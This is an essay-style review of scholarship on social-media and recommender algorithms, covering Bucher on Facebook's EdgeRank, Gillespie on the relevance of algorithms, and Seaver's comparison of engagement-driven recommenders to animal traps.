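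Bucher adds two ways the feed encourages this. Communication stories, with their invitations to "view all 14 comments", make it look as if everybody is taking part, so participation seems normal and silence odd. A post with many responses also reaches more people, who can then respond to it. Bucher contrasts this with the common claim of the time that social media were democratic and gave everyone a voice.

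Bucher calls visibility a reward rather than a punishment, but a page later she writes that Facebook punishes people with invisibility if they do not participate. A threat of invisibility can govern only users who suspect that the feed leaves things out, just as a prisoner who had never heard of the panopticon's tower would have no reason to behave. A reward can also influence users who have no such suspicion. Someone whose photographs get more likes than her opinions may post more photographs without wondering why.

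Hatmaker's *EdgeRank is dead, and other updates about the Facebook News Feed algorithm* reports research in which 62.5 per cent of participants did not know, or were not sure, that any rules governed the feed. Bucher concedes that many individuals may be unaware of the ranking. Her evidence of anxiety about it comes from businesses, which were already paying for "News Feed Optimization". When she searched Google for "EdgeRank", nearly all of the first twenty results came from marketers and similar firms. The word "threat" suits those firms well, but "reward" is safer for the majority in Hatmaker's report.

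In *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks*, Bernstein, Bakshy and two colleagues, all affiliated with Facebook, used the company's logs to measure who saw the posts of about 220,000 American users in June 2012. The median post appeared on the screens of 35 per cent of the user's friends. For posts with no likes or comments, the median was still 28.9 per cent, and nine in ten of them reached between about 2 and 55 per cent. This suggests that a post without responses was far from invisible. The findings are compatible with Bucher's 12 per cent, because she measured the share of stories that one reader's feed showed her, and by 2012 Facebook had merged the two feeds.

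Bernstein and colleagues found that Facebook users underestimated their audience. They asked 589 people how many friends had seen a particular post of theirs. The median guess was 20 and the median audience was 78. Nearly half wanted a larger audience, which fits Bucher's picture of people who feel overlooked, but about as many were satisfied. People mostly said they had guessed, or had based their estimates on likes and comments or on how many friends they had. The researchers suggest that a user may find it more comfortable to believe nobody saw a post than to believe many saw it and nobody liked it. They don't list Facebook's ranking of the feed among their explanations. Users may therefore feel invisible as much because their friends don't respond as because of EdgeRank.

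Jenny Davis, writing in December 2012 on the sociology blog Cyborgology, liked Bucher's reversal of Foucault but found Bucher too deterministic. Davis argues that a person can become visible by going to a party where others photograph and tag her, and that a user who does everything the ranking favours may still vanish because friends tire of her baby pictures and hide her. Hiding is the stronger counterexample because the viewer makes the decision, whereas a tag is itself an edge and the photograph still has to get through the ranking. Davis also objects that users can be exposed and invisible at the same time, and that they worry about both. EdgeRank's formula supports this objection, because Facebook could calculate affinity only by recording private messages and visits to profiles, including those of users it hid from their friends.

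### Whether the argument needs a fixed formula

Most of Bucher's argument would still hold if Facebook ranked posts by a different method. It requires that a feed show only part of what people post, that it favour some people over others, and that responses from friends make a post more likely to be shown. A learned model can meet all three conditions, and so could a newspaper editor choosing which letters to print. Uncertainty about the ranking rule may even strengthen the threat of invisibility, just as a prisoner in the panopticon behaves because he does not know when the guard is looking. Bucher thought her argument had become more pressing after Facebook redesigned the feed in September 2011, though she also said the redesign made her study a historical object.

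Bucher's claim about the norm is more fragile. People can adjust their behaviour to a standard only if it stays in place long enough for them to learn it. In the formula as Bucher gives it, a comment counts for more than a like for every viewer, so users and marketers can learn to seek comments. Bernstein and colleagues write that by 2012 the feed's criteria included the estimated likelihood that a particular viewer would interact. By that criterion, the same post can rank higher for one friend than for another, and a user who comments all day gains only as far as her friends tend to respond to her. She may still fear being overlooked, but it is harder for her to work out how to prevent it.

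### Who learns from the reward

Bucher only partly explains what EdgeRank was meant to maximize. Facebook's word "interesting" is a term of praise, and she observes that in practice it was measured by interaction. *The world of Edgerank* (Carlsen and Birkbak, 2016) more directly describes a world ordered by recent engagement. But the fact that a formula counts interactions doesn't show that the company wants more of them. Bucher comes close to that claim when she says that the ranking serves "commercial and monetary purposes", and she guesses that Facebook gives extra weight to interactions with products it wants to promote, such as Questions and Places. She does not say whether Facebook was trying to increase comments, time spent or return visits. The Next Web article that she quotes on EdgeRank's power said more bluntly that the longer people engage with content, the better it is for Facebook.

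Bucher first calls the feed an "automated and predetermined selection mechanism", but later insists that algorithms are more than rigid, pre-programmed structures and are also "fluid, adaptable and mutable". In the later passage, she is explaining that what EdgeRank does with her data depends on her and on her relationships with her friends, rather than describing machine learning. A fixed formula can also produce results that depend on the user in this way. For example, if Ingrid starts sending Tom messages, her affinity towards him rises from 0.5 to perhaps 0.8 and his posts move up her feed, while the weight of a comment stays at 4.

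In her conclusion, Bucher also stresses that Facebook is "never finished", by which she means that the company keeps rewriting its software. Neither kind of change involves fitting the rule to records of behaviour. This description is accurate for EdgeRank, because its engineers had used no machine learning, but it would be wrong for the system that may have produced her screenshots.

Her account of authorship is also mixed. Her architectural language favours the designer, since somebody designs a building before anyone moves in, and she writes of assumptions that Facebook has "inscribed" in the ranking. Yet she also says that EdgeRank does not simply act on users from above, and that its power arises from its relations with them. The loop she describes could easily have results that nobody chose. Probably nobody at Facebook decided that Phil's friends should not see his first week of posts.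 The Next Web article contains a more serious case. It tells companies that comments count most, suggests that those with enough conviction post something about the coming presidential election and watch the comments arrive, and warns that political comments often lead to polarization. Engineers probably chose the weight for comments because they take effort, but it had become a reason to start arguments. Bucher cites the article but does not discuss this advice, which would have shown how a hand-written formula can have effects its designers did not intend.

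Bucher comes closest to describing a learned system when she discusses feedback. Users can respond only to what they see, and their responses raise their affinity with the people who posted it, so they see more from those people. Each comment changes one of the numbers that go into the formula, but the loop has no step that uses the record of responses to change the formula itself.

Bucher's use of "reward" is easy to confuse with the term in reinforcement learning, where a reward trains the policy that chooses the posts. In her account, users learn by trying different kinds of post, seeing which bring responses, and making more of those. Training could also adapt the ranking to users in the same feed, but Bucher describes only how users adapt to the ranking.

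In Bucher's account, users can still affect the rule, but only through Facebook's employees. She expects the weights to depend on Facebook's incentives at any given time, so staff who saw people ignoring a new feature could raise its weight. Cox and his co-worker had done something similar when they read the emails and turned the knobs. However many people learned to write posts that drew comments, a comment would keep its weight of 4 until someone at Facebook changed it.

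## 2012 to 2014: Gillespie on the relevance of algorithms

Tarleton Gillespie, then at Cornell University, tried to cover more than Bucher, who had studied one feed on one website. "The Relevance of Algorithms", Gillespie's chapter in the MIT Press anthology *Media Technologies*, discusses search engines, lists of trending topics, social media feeds and recommendations. Gillespie calls them all "public relevance algorithms" because each picks out what is supposed to matter most to the person looking.

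When he released the draft in 2012, Gillespie explained that the subject came partly from his research on how platforms handle offensive material. Besides deleting it, companies had begun to steer some users quietly away from it while leaving it available to others. People at the company have to decide what to steer users away from, and such decisions are prominent throughout the essay.

Gillespie defines an algorithm broadly, as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output through specified calculations. A person could carry one out by hand, given enough time. The definition covers both EdgeRank and the matrix factorization that Netflix adopted. Gillespie is more interested in what such systems have in common, which is that people rely on calculation to find out what they need to know. He considers this as momentous as relying on experts, the scientific method or the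 word of God.

Gillespie divides the subject into six dimensions: what gets into the database, what companies know about their users, how a program evaluates relevance, how companies claim to be objective, how users adapt, and how the results portray the public.

### Databases and the users they describe

An algorithm can rank only what its database contains. Gillespie compares a critic who ignores the database to someone who studies the speeches at a protest without noticing that some speakers never got past the park gates. In his example, Amazon mislabelled books as "adult" in 2009, which he says removed more than 57,000 gay-friendly titles from the sales lists.

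Gillespie's number is right, but his description of the affected books is too narrow. In the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon expands on book glitch*, a company spokesman put the total at 57,310 books and denied that the error was limited to gay and lesbian titles. The affected categories included health, reproductive medicine and erotica. Salon (2009) printed a fuller statement, which adds that the error affected customers worldwide and also removed the books from Amazon's main product search. Amazon was defending itself against a charge of discrimination, so its account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, it supports Gillespie's argument, since one wrong label hid medical books along with a biography of Ellen DeGeneres. Customers also did not learn that Amazon deliberately excluded adult books from its sales ranking until other books disappeared by mistake.

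Gillespie's second heading, "cycles of anticipation", covers how companies learn about and predict their users. A company knows only what it can record about a person, and treats that record as the person. The recommendation service Hunch.com boasted that it could predict a user's preferences with 80 to 85 per cent accuracy from the answers to five questions. Five questions with two possible answers each would divide people into only 32 groups, but Gillespie argues that such a crude portrait was good enough for the company's purposes. He borrows the researcher Ellen Balka's term "shadow bodies" for these portraits, which emphasize some aspects of a person and overlook others. He expects the questions that sort consumers most efficiently to become more important as measures of the public.

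### No independent measure of relevance

Gillespie comes closest to the ranking itself in his third dimension, the evaluation of relevance. Google said at the time that its search engine examined over 200 signals for every query. A signal is any recorded property that might indicate a useful page, such as the words on it or the links to it. When its rival Bing claimed 1,000, Google replied that each of its 200 had up to 50 variations, which made nearly 10,000. Neither figure showed how the company combined its signals.

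Gillespie argues that relevance is a judgement, like newsworthiness, and that no list of signals could settle it. Nobody has an independent measure of which results are most relevant to a query. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car, and nothing about the pages determines which should come first. Engineers therefore decide which results look right and adjust the program until it produces them, or they treat a user's quick click with no further search as a sign of satisfaction. Gillespie concludes that anyone who accuses a search engine of bias is assuming an unbiased ranking that does not exist.

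Gillespie's conclusion is too strong. Some queries have a correct answer, such as the boiling point of ethanol. And a critic can show bias without knowing the perfect order. If a search engine ranked its own shopping pages above a rival's, and the order reversed when an investigator swapped the names on otherwise identical pages, that would be evidence of favouritism on any view of relevance. His argument applies best to the many cases where several orders are defensible and somebody has to choose.

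Gillespie suggests looking for these choices in the criteria themselves, in the company's commercial aims, and in its assumptions about what counts as knowledge. One such assumption, built into PageRank, is that links from popular sites should count for more. Gillespie quotes the programmer Seth Finkelstein, who calls this a "shareholder democracy". A news site that hides a comment thread once complaints reach a certain ratio to views has made a similar judgement about how heated a public argument should get. The software then applies that judgement automatically, and few readers notice that anyone made it.

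The companies rarely publish their criteria in detail, and Gillespie, like Granka, accepts that doing so would help spammers. His main example is Twitter Trends, a list of ten terms that Twitter presented as the most vigorously discussed at that moment, worldwide or in one place. During the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011, supporters noticed that #occupywallstreet was missing from the New York list and suspected censorship. Gillespie's *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?* (2012) examines the charge at greater length than the chapter does.

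Twitter had explained that Trends favored terms whose use was accelerating and that spread across separate clusters of users, rather than simply those with the most mentions. The algorithm also took into account whether the tweets were original or mostly copies, and set a higher threshold for a term that had trended before. A simplified version shows how a large movement could fail to trend. Suppose a program divides a term's mentions in the past hour by its average hourly mentions over the past week. If #occupywallstreet has averaged 2,000 and rises to 2,400, it scores 1.2. If a television finale has averaged 50 and rises to 1,000, it scores 20 and makes the list with fewer than half as many mentions.

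Gilad Lotan of the firm SocialFlow reached much the same conclusion from the data. Nieman Lab, a journalism website, reported his finding that the movement's steady growth had hurt its chances of trending. #OccupyWallStreet trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco but not in New York, and #OccupyBoston trended in many cities but never in Boston.

Gillespie doesn't claim to know why #occupywallstreet failed to trend on Twitter, but he lists seven possible reasons. The reasons range from censorship to the possibility that the term stayed off the list because it never got the extra attention that being listed brings. He can show, however, that Twitter had alternatives. It could have favoured terms that one cluster of users was discussing intensely, which would have helped #occupywallstreet and shown other users a discussion they knew nothing about. In a 2014 interview with Nieman Lab,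 he proposed that platforms display differently ranked lists side by side, or let users adjust the settings and see how the ranking changes.

Twitter Trends suits Gillespie's approach unusually well. Twitter described it as a set of tests and thresholds, and someone at the company could have set each of them differently. People also make choices when they build a recommender fitted to records of behaviour, but it may have no setting that corresponds to a preference for new topics over old ones.

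### Objectivity, practice and calculated publics

Gillespie's fourth dimension concerns the claim that algorithms are objective. Google regularly said that it did not manipulate its results, but it had altered them after complaints about a racist image of Michelle Obama, and it offered a filter that kept sexual images from minors. Gillespie does not think the company was simply lying. He compares its belief in its own neutrality to journalists' norm of objectivity. Journalists also follow set procedures for selecting information and use those procedures to defend what they select. However, they appeal to training and professional commitment, while a search company appeals to the absence of human intervention.

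The fifth dimension, "entanglement with practice", concerns how users respond to algorithms. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, built its search on the photographs that its members had posted. This gave members who wanted an audience a reason to choose subjects and compositions that the search seemed to favour. Gillespie describes this as a recursive loop between the algorithm's calculations and those of people. His other examples include teenagers who added unrelated brand names to their Facebook updates in the hope of greater visibility, and file sharers who misspelled Britney Spears's name so that the record industry's software would miss their copies.

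Gillespie is cautious about how far such adaptation goes. He describes some theories as "muscular", including Bucher's argument that EdgeRank encourages users to become participatory subjects, and says his own case doesn't need them. He also admits that changes in people's worldviews are much easier to theorize about than to document. His Flickr example is a hypothesis about what photographers may do, and he doesn't measure their pictures.

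Gillespie's sixth dimension is "calculated publics", groups that exist because a program has computed them. When Amazon recommends a book that "customers like you" bought, it invites the reader to feel an affinity with people whom only Amazon can identify. She belongs to this group because of how the company measures similarity, whereas she could choose to join or leave a book club. Gillespie contrasts such groups with the publics that people form for themselves online.

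Gillespie also distinguishes calculated publics from the results of opinion polls. A pollster has to worry about whether a sample represents everyone else, while a platform can count all its users. The main problem with a platform's picture of the public is that the company has its own reasons for producing it, and accuracy may not be the most important of them. This account of calculated publics does not depend on hand-written criteria. A group of customers whom matrix factorization has placed close together is a calculated public even if no employee could name what they share.

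### Human choices behind the mechanism

Early in the essay, Gillespie argues that scholars must resist "putting the technology in the explanatory driver's seat" and look instead for the "warm human and institutional choices" behind the cold mechanism. This is a warning against technological determinism, the view that a technology brings about social change by itself. Where a determinist might say that Trends made public debate shallower, Gillespie would ask who decided that a topic should face a higher threshold to trend a second time, and why so many people treated the list as a fair picture of public concern.

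The rule also makes it harder for companies to disown their results. Gillespie quotes the critic Evgeny Morozov, who thought Google's founders preferred to treat technology as an autonomous, objective force rather than worry about biases in their systems. In a later essay on the word "algorithm", Gillespie called it a talisman that companies use to ward off blame. Culture Digitally's *Keyword*, which announced the published version, gives the example of blaming "Facebook's algorithm", which can shift responsibility away from the company that designed it.

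Scholars who look for a choice behind every result may have trouble explaining results that nobody chose. Gillespie discusses two such results. In the first, which Michael Zimmer reported in 2007, people who searched Google for "she invented" were asked if they meant "he invented". Gillespie explains that "he invented" is far more common on the web than "she invented", so the program treated the rarer phrase as a typing error. He remarks that Google is less sexist here than we are. This explanation shifts responsibility from the designers to society, but it leaves out the engineers' decision to use the frequency of a phrase as evidence of what a searcher meant. The program suggested "he invented" because of that decision, though the engineers may not have foreseen the suggestion, and Google later changed it.

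The second case comes from *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*, an article in Xtra Magazine by the communication scholar Mike Ananny. In April 2011, Ananny was installing Grindr, a dating app for gay men, from Google's Android Market when he saw "Sex Offender Search" at the top of the list of related apps. He considered four explanations, none of which satisfied him. The same people might be downloading both apps, a human curator might have linked them, the program might treat their categories as similar, or it might have matched keywords. He thought an overlap in downloads unlikely because the audiences were so different, and the one word he found in both descriptions, "sex", also appeared in an app about marine biology.

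Gillespie adds that even the operators of the market could not easily explain the association. Ananny's article does not report this and contains no statement from them. Gillespie's claim is a plausible guess if the system learned from downloads, but a keyword match would have been easy to explain. Gillespie wonders whether the program made an error, matched the apps too bluntly, or detected a link that people in our culture regularly make between homosexuality and predatory behaviour.

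A program that learns from downloads could also produce such a link without any widespread prejudice. Suppose that one in 1,000 of all users installs the sex offender app, but ten of the first 1,000 Grindr users do. A program that ranks related apps by this ratio would rate the app as ten times more likely than usual to interest a Grindr user, based on ten people. They might be parents, journalists or one group of friends. No one would have decided to connect the apps, but the engineers would be responsible for choosing a measure that gives so much influence to small numbers, and for leaving the recommendation in place once they knew about it. A scholar following Gillespie's rule would find those decisions only if she already understood how the measure worked.

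### How much weight learning carries

Gillespie clearly knew that behaviour could alter these systems, since he writes that "every click, every query, changes the tool incrementally". He may be describing learning, but he doesn't say whether engineers use the click to refit the formula or the click only adds to a total that a fixed formula uses, as a message from Ingrid to Tom raises her affinity in EdgeRank. The sentence ends a paragraph on what companies know about their users. The next paragraph takes up privacy, and nothing later in the essay depends on the sentence.

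Gillespie uses A/B tests to argue that outsiders cannot inspect "the algorithm", because a search engine runs several versions at once and changes them without notice. He writes that companies then adopt the adjustments users prefer. But users in such a test don't compare the versions. The company chooses a measure and calls the higher score a preference. Gillespie had just argued that no neutral measure of relevance exists, and the same argument applies to this measure of preference.

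The recursive loop matters much more. Without it, Gillespie's fifth dimension would describe only how users adapt to algorithms, which is most of what Bucher describes. Gillespie also describes how this adaptation feeds back, since the photographs people take with the search in mind become part of the archive it searches. He therefore gives a fuller account of feedback than Bucher, though he leaves open whether engineers fit the next version to that archive. In explaining Flickr's design, he mentions cost, technical efficiency, legal obligations and business needs.

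In his conclusion, Gillespie contrasts editors, who rely on the subjective choices of trained experts, with algorithms, which either automate a substitute for human judgement or "unearth patterns across collected social traces". A program that hides threads above a set ratio of complaints automates a judgement someone has already made, whereas the winning entries for the Netflix Prize found patterns. Almost all of his section on relevance concerns the first kind of algorithm. He returns to the second only in the last paragraph, where he warns of "unexpected and ineffable associations". "Ineffable" makes them sound beyond explanation, but an engineer with the download records could probably have explained why the apps were associated.

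The essay's account of what algorithms optimise for is strongest on search. Gillespie describes a measure, quick clicks with no follow-up search, and says that it stands for satisfaction rather than relevance. This measure is quite different from engagement. Suppose one version of a search engine gives people their answer after one query and 20 seconds, and another after three queries and 90 seconds. A team using Gillespie's measure of satisfaction would keep the first version, while a team that wants more time on the site would keep the second. Because he discusses search and social feeds together as matters of relevance, a reader could miss that the same behaviour may count as failure in search and success in a feed. He comes nearer to engagement in *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?*, where he calls Twitter's Trends "a means to entice and retain users". He presents this as one of the company's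 business aims and does not suggest that it tuned the list to achieve it.

Gillespie's emphasis on criteria was reasonable for the systems of 2012 that companies described as signals and thresholds, as Google and Twitter did, but it was a poorer guide to Netflix. It was also less adequate for later feeds built on learned predictions, though his argument that no independent measure of relevance exists applies to them with little change. An engineer who trains a model to predict clicks no longer has to judge which of two posts looks right, but she still has to decide that the model should predict clicks.

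In June 2014, the year the chapter appeared in print, Gillespie made much of this explicit in *Algorithm* (Gillespie, 2014), a draft for a collection on digital keywords. He explained that designers first turn a broad social goal into a measurable target, such as the likelihood that a user clicks on one of the first five results. They then train the program on examples that they or past users have certified, and tune its settings. He suggested that the values that matter to sociologists lie mostly in the choice of target and the preparation of the training data, and much less in what engineers call the algorithm.

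The draft answers the questions of target and learning far better than the chapter does, and it still follows the rule of method, since people choose the target and prepare the data. The remaining difficulty is authorship. Gillespie describes two errors that can make training go wrong, which are that new data don't match the old or that designers left out something important. But a model can also succeed by its own measure, on data just like its training data, by raising that measure in a way nobody expected.

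Gillespie's later study, *Algorithmically recognizable*, examines feedback in more detail. He warned against treating algorithms as mechanisms with built-in values, and followed a campaign by the columnist Dan Savage to attach an obscene definition to Senator Rick Santorum's name. Savage's site was the top Google result for the name for nearly a decade. Journalists wrote about the ranking, comedians joked about it, and people searched to see for themselves. Their links and clicks gave Google more evidence that the site was relevant. Savage started this deliberately, but he did not control the news cycle that kept it going. The site abruptly lost its position in 2012, during Santorum's presidential campaign. Gillespie suggested recent changes to Google's algorithm as a possible cause but could not confirm it.

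## 2011 to 2022: Seaver on recommenders as traps

Gillespie urged scholars to look for the people behind an algorithm, but his essay relied mostly on published work by companies, journalists and other scholars. Between 2011 and 2016, Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, did fieldwork with developers of music recommenders across the United States. Companies were slow to let him in. Their lawyers worried about what might get out, he recalls in *Slaps Roof of Algorithm*, an interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet. So he interviewed developers, some repeatedly over several years, and spent time with them at research conferences, until a company he calls Whisper took him on for a three-month internship.

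"Captivating Algorithms" opens with Seaver meeting Mike, the Chief Scientist of Willow, a personalized radio company. Both names are pseudonyms. A Willow listener types in an artist's name and gets an endless stream of similar music, which changes as she skips or rates songs. Mike had been the company's first engineer and, for a time, the only one working on its algorithm. By the time they met, he was running "teams of teams", and the algorithm had become dozens of smaller ones. One analysed how a song sounded, another how often a user clicked, and a master algorithm combined their outputs to choose the next song. The system also gave a skip more or less weight depending on how often that listener skipped.

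None of this works for someone who has just signed up, because the company has no record of her yet. Engineers call this the cold start problem. Mike's solution for the first week was to play the hits. "Get them addicted," he said, adding that he was "just trying to get you hooked". He had also told Seaver that his job was to make sure the music was awesome, and he seemed to see no conflict between the two. Seaver heard similar talk of hooking and capturing users in university labs and corporate offices, though he doesn't say how many of the developers he met talked this way. In his article, he explains how they came to describe their work like this, then takes the metaphor seriously and compares recommenders with animal traps.

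### Why developers gave up on RMSE

Ringo, one of the first music recommenders, came out of the MIT Media Lab in 1994 and told enthusiasts which CDs to buy. Users had to put some work into their profiles, and they still found music in other ways. Developers at the time saw recommenders as a way to help people who had more messages, films or songs than they could look through. As the field grew, researchers came to judge these systems by root mean squared error (RMSE), the measure of prediction error that Netflix used for its prize. They assumed that the more accurately a system predicted people's ratings, the more it would satisfy them.

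People often gave the same item different ratings at different times. Suppose a listener gives a song five stars when she is cheerful and four when she is tired, and is cheerful half the time. The best single prediction is 4.5, which is always half a star off, so no program can get below an RMSE of 0.5 on that song unless it has data on her mood. Researchers called this limit the "magic barrier". Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, describe it as the lowest error an optimal recommender could reach. A program that gets a lower error on a given set of ratings has only fitted the noise in them.

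Researchers then began surveying users and found that, beyond a certain point, lower RMSE no longer went with greater satisfaction. Seaver watched opinion shift at RecSys, the field's annual conference. In Dublin in 2012, the organizers of a workshop on evaluation "beyond RMSE" reported a general consensus that RMSE was a poor proxy for satisfaction. Two years later, in Silicon Valley, Netflix's head of algorithm engineering showed a slide with an enormous, crossed-out "RMSE".

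These findings explain why developers lost faith in RMSE, but not why they turned to retention. They could have kept using surveys, which had exposed the problem. Seaver explains their choice by changes in business and data. Researchers were moving from universities into companies, and the companies were moving to streaming. He says that Netflix now wanted to keep people streaming so that they would go on paying. But Netflix had charged its DVD customers a monthly subscription too, so it already had a reason to keep them, and the bigger change was probably in what it could observe.

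In the podcast interview, Seaver points out that a streaming service has to know which song a listener is playing so that it can send it, and has to keep a record so that it can pay for it. He calls such data "infrastructure shaped". Developers could therefore infer people's preferences from logs that the companies already kept. They treated a skipped song or an abandoned video as a low rating and a repeated song as a high one. These "implicit" ratings were far more plentiful than star ratings, and developers also thought them more truthful. Seaver traces that trust to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people do rather than what they report about themselves. The idea of implicit ratings was as old as the field. In 1994 the designers of GroupLens had already proposed that the time someone spent reading an article could show interest in it, but they had nothing like a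 streaming company's logs.

Developers had also begun to release small changes continually and evaluate them within weeks or even days, so they needed a measure they could get from the logs just as quickly. Mike boasted that Willow had measured "every single change" for its "listening and retentive impact".

The last step was to interpret the logs as evidence of satisfaction with the whole service. If playing a song again meant that a user liked the song, coming back to Willow meant that she liked Willow. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that they now focused on their members' enjoyment, which they measured by how much people watched and how long they kept subscribing. Seaver thinks treating use as satisfaction eased a tension inside the companies. Developers often told him that they wanted to help users, while the business staff wanted to capture them, and both groups could now try to raise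 the same measure. The inference is much weaker for a service than for a song, since a subscriber may stay because all her playlists are there or because she has forgotten to cancel.

### What a retention measure counts

Seaver calls the new measures "captivation metrics". They include the number of people who use a service in a given day or month, and "dwell time", the length of a single session. He contrasts these metrics, which follow what people do over time, with RMSE, which compares two snapshots of ratings.

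Suppose Willow tries two versions of its system, each on 1,000 new listeners. Version A predicts their ratings with an RMSE of 0.80 stars, and 300 of its listeners are still using the service after 30 days. Version B's predictions are worse, with an RMSE of 0.95, but 360 of its listeners stay. An engineer who judged by error would keep A, while one who judged by retention would keep B. The second engineer wouldn't need predicted ratings, but she would have to run both versions on real people and wait a month instead of using a file of old data.

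Retention also gives a system more ways to succeed. The Netflix Prize teams could not change the stored ratings, but a version tested on live listeners can score higher by changing the listeners, for example by getting them into the habit of opening the app on the bus. Session length also has no equivalent of an RMSE of zero, which means that every prediction was right, because a longer session scores higher.

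Gillespie had argued that nobody has an independent measure of relevance. Seaver likewise says in the interview that no objective criterion makes a music recommendation correct. Captivation metrics gave developers a number they could act on without solving this problem.

The metrics can rank services differently. If 100 people each listen on three days of a 30-day month, a service has 100 monthly users and an average of ten daily users. A service with only 20 listeners who listen every day has 20 monthly users and 20 daily users. Dwell time is another metric, and it increases even when a playlist is left running in an empty room.

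Even so, Seaver identifies the target much more exactly than Bucher or Gillespie did. He says what Netflix and Willow measured, and reports that investors cared so much about such figures that startups displayed them on screens in their offices. Other measures survived but typically ranked below engagement. But he mostly describes a way of judging systems. Developers read the logs, designed changes to draw more activity from users, and checked whether retention rose. He doesn't say that anyone trained a model with retention as its reward, which would have removed the developers' guesses from part of this process.

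### Captology and its critics

Mike's talk of hooking resembled advice that was popular in Silicon Valley at the time. In 1998 the psychologist B. J. Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford to study what he called "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". One of its alumni, Nir Eyal, wrote *Hooked* (2014), which teaches companies to build products that people use out of habit. Seaver traces such advice to the experiments of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose caged pigeons pressed a lever incessantly when it released food only some of the time. Seaver doesn't think Mike was quoting Eyal. He uses "captology" more loosely than Fogg, for the software industry's common-sense view that people are creatures of habit whom the right design can catch.

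Fogg defines persuasion as a "noncoercive" attempt to change attitudes or behaviour, which rules out force and trickery. Seaver calls this an ethical shield, because it lets a company answer that it cannot make anyone do anything. The link between "captology" and "capture" embarrassed Fogg, who later preferred "behavior design". Critics accused the same companies of hijacking people's minds, and some of these critics had the same training. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the campaign Time Well Spent, had been a product manager at Google and had studied in Fogg's lab. The two sides disagreed about whether the techniques left users free, but both assumed that they worked as behaviourists said.

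Seaver wanted a comparison that did not start by treating people as either free or coerced. He was already using the trap in April 2015, in a talk that the research institute Data & Society announced as *Databite No. 33*. The announcement cites Kate Crawford's suggestion that critics of algorithms suffer from a "metaphor gap", and offers the trap to fill it.

### Spears, baskets and a chimpanzee

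Seaver took the comparison from two anthropologists. The earlier was Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian Institution who surveyed the animal traps of indigenous Americans in 1900. Mason defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". In one trap he described, a bear releases the weight that kills it by crouching between logs and pulling a trigger. To build it, a hunter must have studied what bears eat, what they like and how they move. Seaver remarks that Mason was describing persuasive technologies 98 years before Fogg opened his lab.

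The later source is Alfred Gell's *Vogel's Net* (1996), an essay on whether an animal trap could count as a work of art. Gell had in mind a New York exhibition that had shown a Zande hunting net from Central Africa as if it were a modern sculpture. He argued that traps express ideas as well as any sculpture does. An arrow trap, for instance, is a model of the hunter, a kind of robot that replaces him. Its cord senses the animal's touch, its trigger processes the signal, and its bow shoots. A trap is also a model of the prey. One giraffe trap follows the outline of a giraffe's lower half, and a rat trap from Vanuatu has the kind of narrow, dark hole that rats like to explore. Gell called the trap a "nexus of intentionalities", meaning that the purposes of hunter and prey meet in one object. He also stressed its "time structure", a long wait followed by a sudden catastrophe.

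Gell repeats a story that Ze, a singer of epics among the Fang of Cameroon, told the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. A snare will not catch a chimpanzee, because a snare tightens when an animal runs, and a chimpanzee in difficulty stops to think. So the hunters Ze knew used a very thin thread that caught on the animal's arm. The chimpanzee could have snapped the thread, but it pulled gently to see what would happen and brought down a bundle with a poisoned arrow.

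It is hard to say whether the hunters persuaded this chimpanzee or forced it. Nobody made it pull the thread, and its own caution killed it, yet nobody would call a poisoned arrow persuasion. Seaver believes that most persuasive technologies fall somewhere between persuasion and force. He therefore uses the word "captivation", which once made no particular distinction between capturing a mind and capturing a body. The term fits Mike's new listener. She chooses to press play and enjoys the hits, which Mike chose because he expects her enjoyment to keep her there.

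Seaver also argues that traps and captivation metrics both depend on what the prey does unwittingly, and that in both the outcome unfolds over time. He extends the point about time from single devices to whole environments. Netflix had begun to personalize its categories and the artwork for each film as well as the list of films, and recommenders now drew on browsing histories and the sensors in people's phones. By then it was practically impossible to use the web without encountering recommenders. Seaver calls infrastructure "a trap in slow motion" and compares it with the bushes that hunters in the Kalahari plant to guide animals towards their snares. An animal walking between the bushes can still eat and move about, but the bushes partly determine its path. Because a slow trap supports the life inside it as well as limiting it, Seaver doubts that anyone can live outside all such traps.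 He suggests that people should "recapture" them for better purposes instead of trying to escape.

Calling every infrastructure a trap arguably makes the idea too broad. Libraries and bus routes would be traps too, and the word would no longer distinguish services that people can leave easily from those they can't. Seaver could answer that some traps hold people more tightly than others, but he offers no way to measure the difference. Rakova and Chowdhury, who worked on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, adopted his metaphor and tried to develop a measure. Their "barrier-to-exit" represents the effort a user has to make before a system's recommendations reflect a change in her preferences.

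A music service might play whichever genre is most common among a listener's last 100 songs. A new mother who has played 100 lullabies and now wants jazz would have to find and play 51 jazz songs herself before the service started to offer them. If the service counted only her last 20 songs, she would need to play only 11. Neither design forces her to listen to anything, so a critic who asked only about coercion would find no difference between them.

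### Whether a trap can learn

Seaver places recommenders "not among artificial intelligences and machine learners" but among traps such as hidden spears and thorn-ribbed baskets. He wants to make algorithms seem less glamorous and show that, like traps, they are products of ordinary engineering. But he sets aside the biggest difference between a recommender and a basket, which is that a recommender learns.

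In Gell's account, building a trap transfers the hunter's knowledge of the animal into an object. That knowledge would survive the hunter's death, and someone who found the trap could work out from its shape how the prey behaves, so Gell says traps can be read as "texts on animal behaviour". With a recommender that engineers fit to listening records, what the model has learned about listeners may never have been in any engineer's mind. An engineer who examines the model may also be unable to tell what it has learned, as happened to the Netflix Prize contestants with some of their factors. And while a trap stays the same after it has caught something, a recommender's record grows with every song that someone plays or skips, and the model's numbers change the next time engineers fit it to that record.

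The contrast is less sharp if the hunter counts as part of the trap. Suppose a man sets ten snares at ankle height and ten at knee height. Over the winter the low ones catch one animal and the high ones catch six, so the next year he sets all 20 at knee height. He has learned which height works better, though he may not know why. Mason's hunters presumably learned much of what they knew this way. Mike's teams did something similar when they measured how each change affected retention and kept the changes that helped. Seaver's comparison can therefore cover trial and error by developers, but it does not cover a model that makes thousands of small adjustments, most of which nobody will ever look at, between one decision by a developer and the next.

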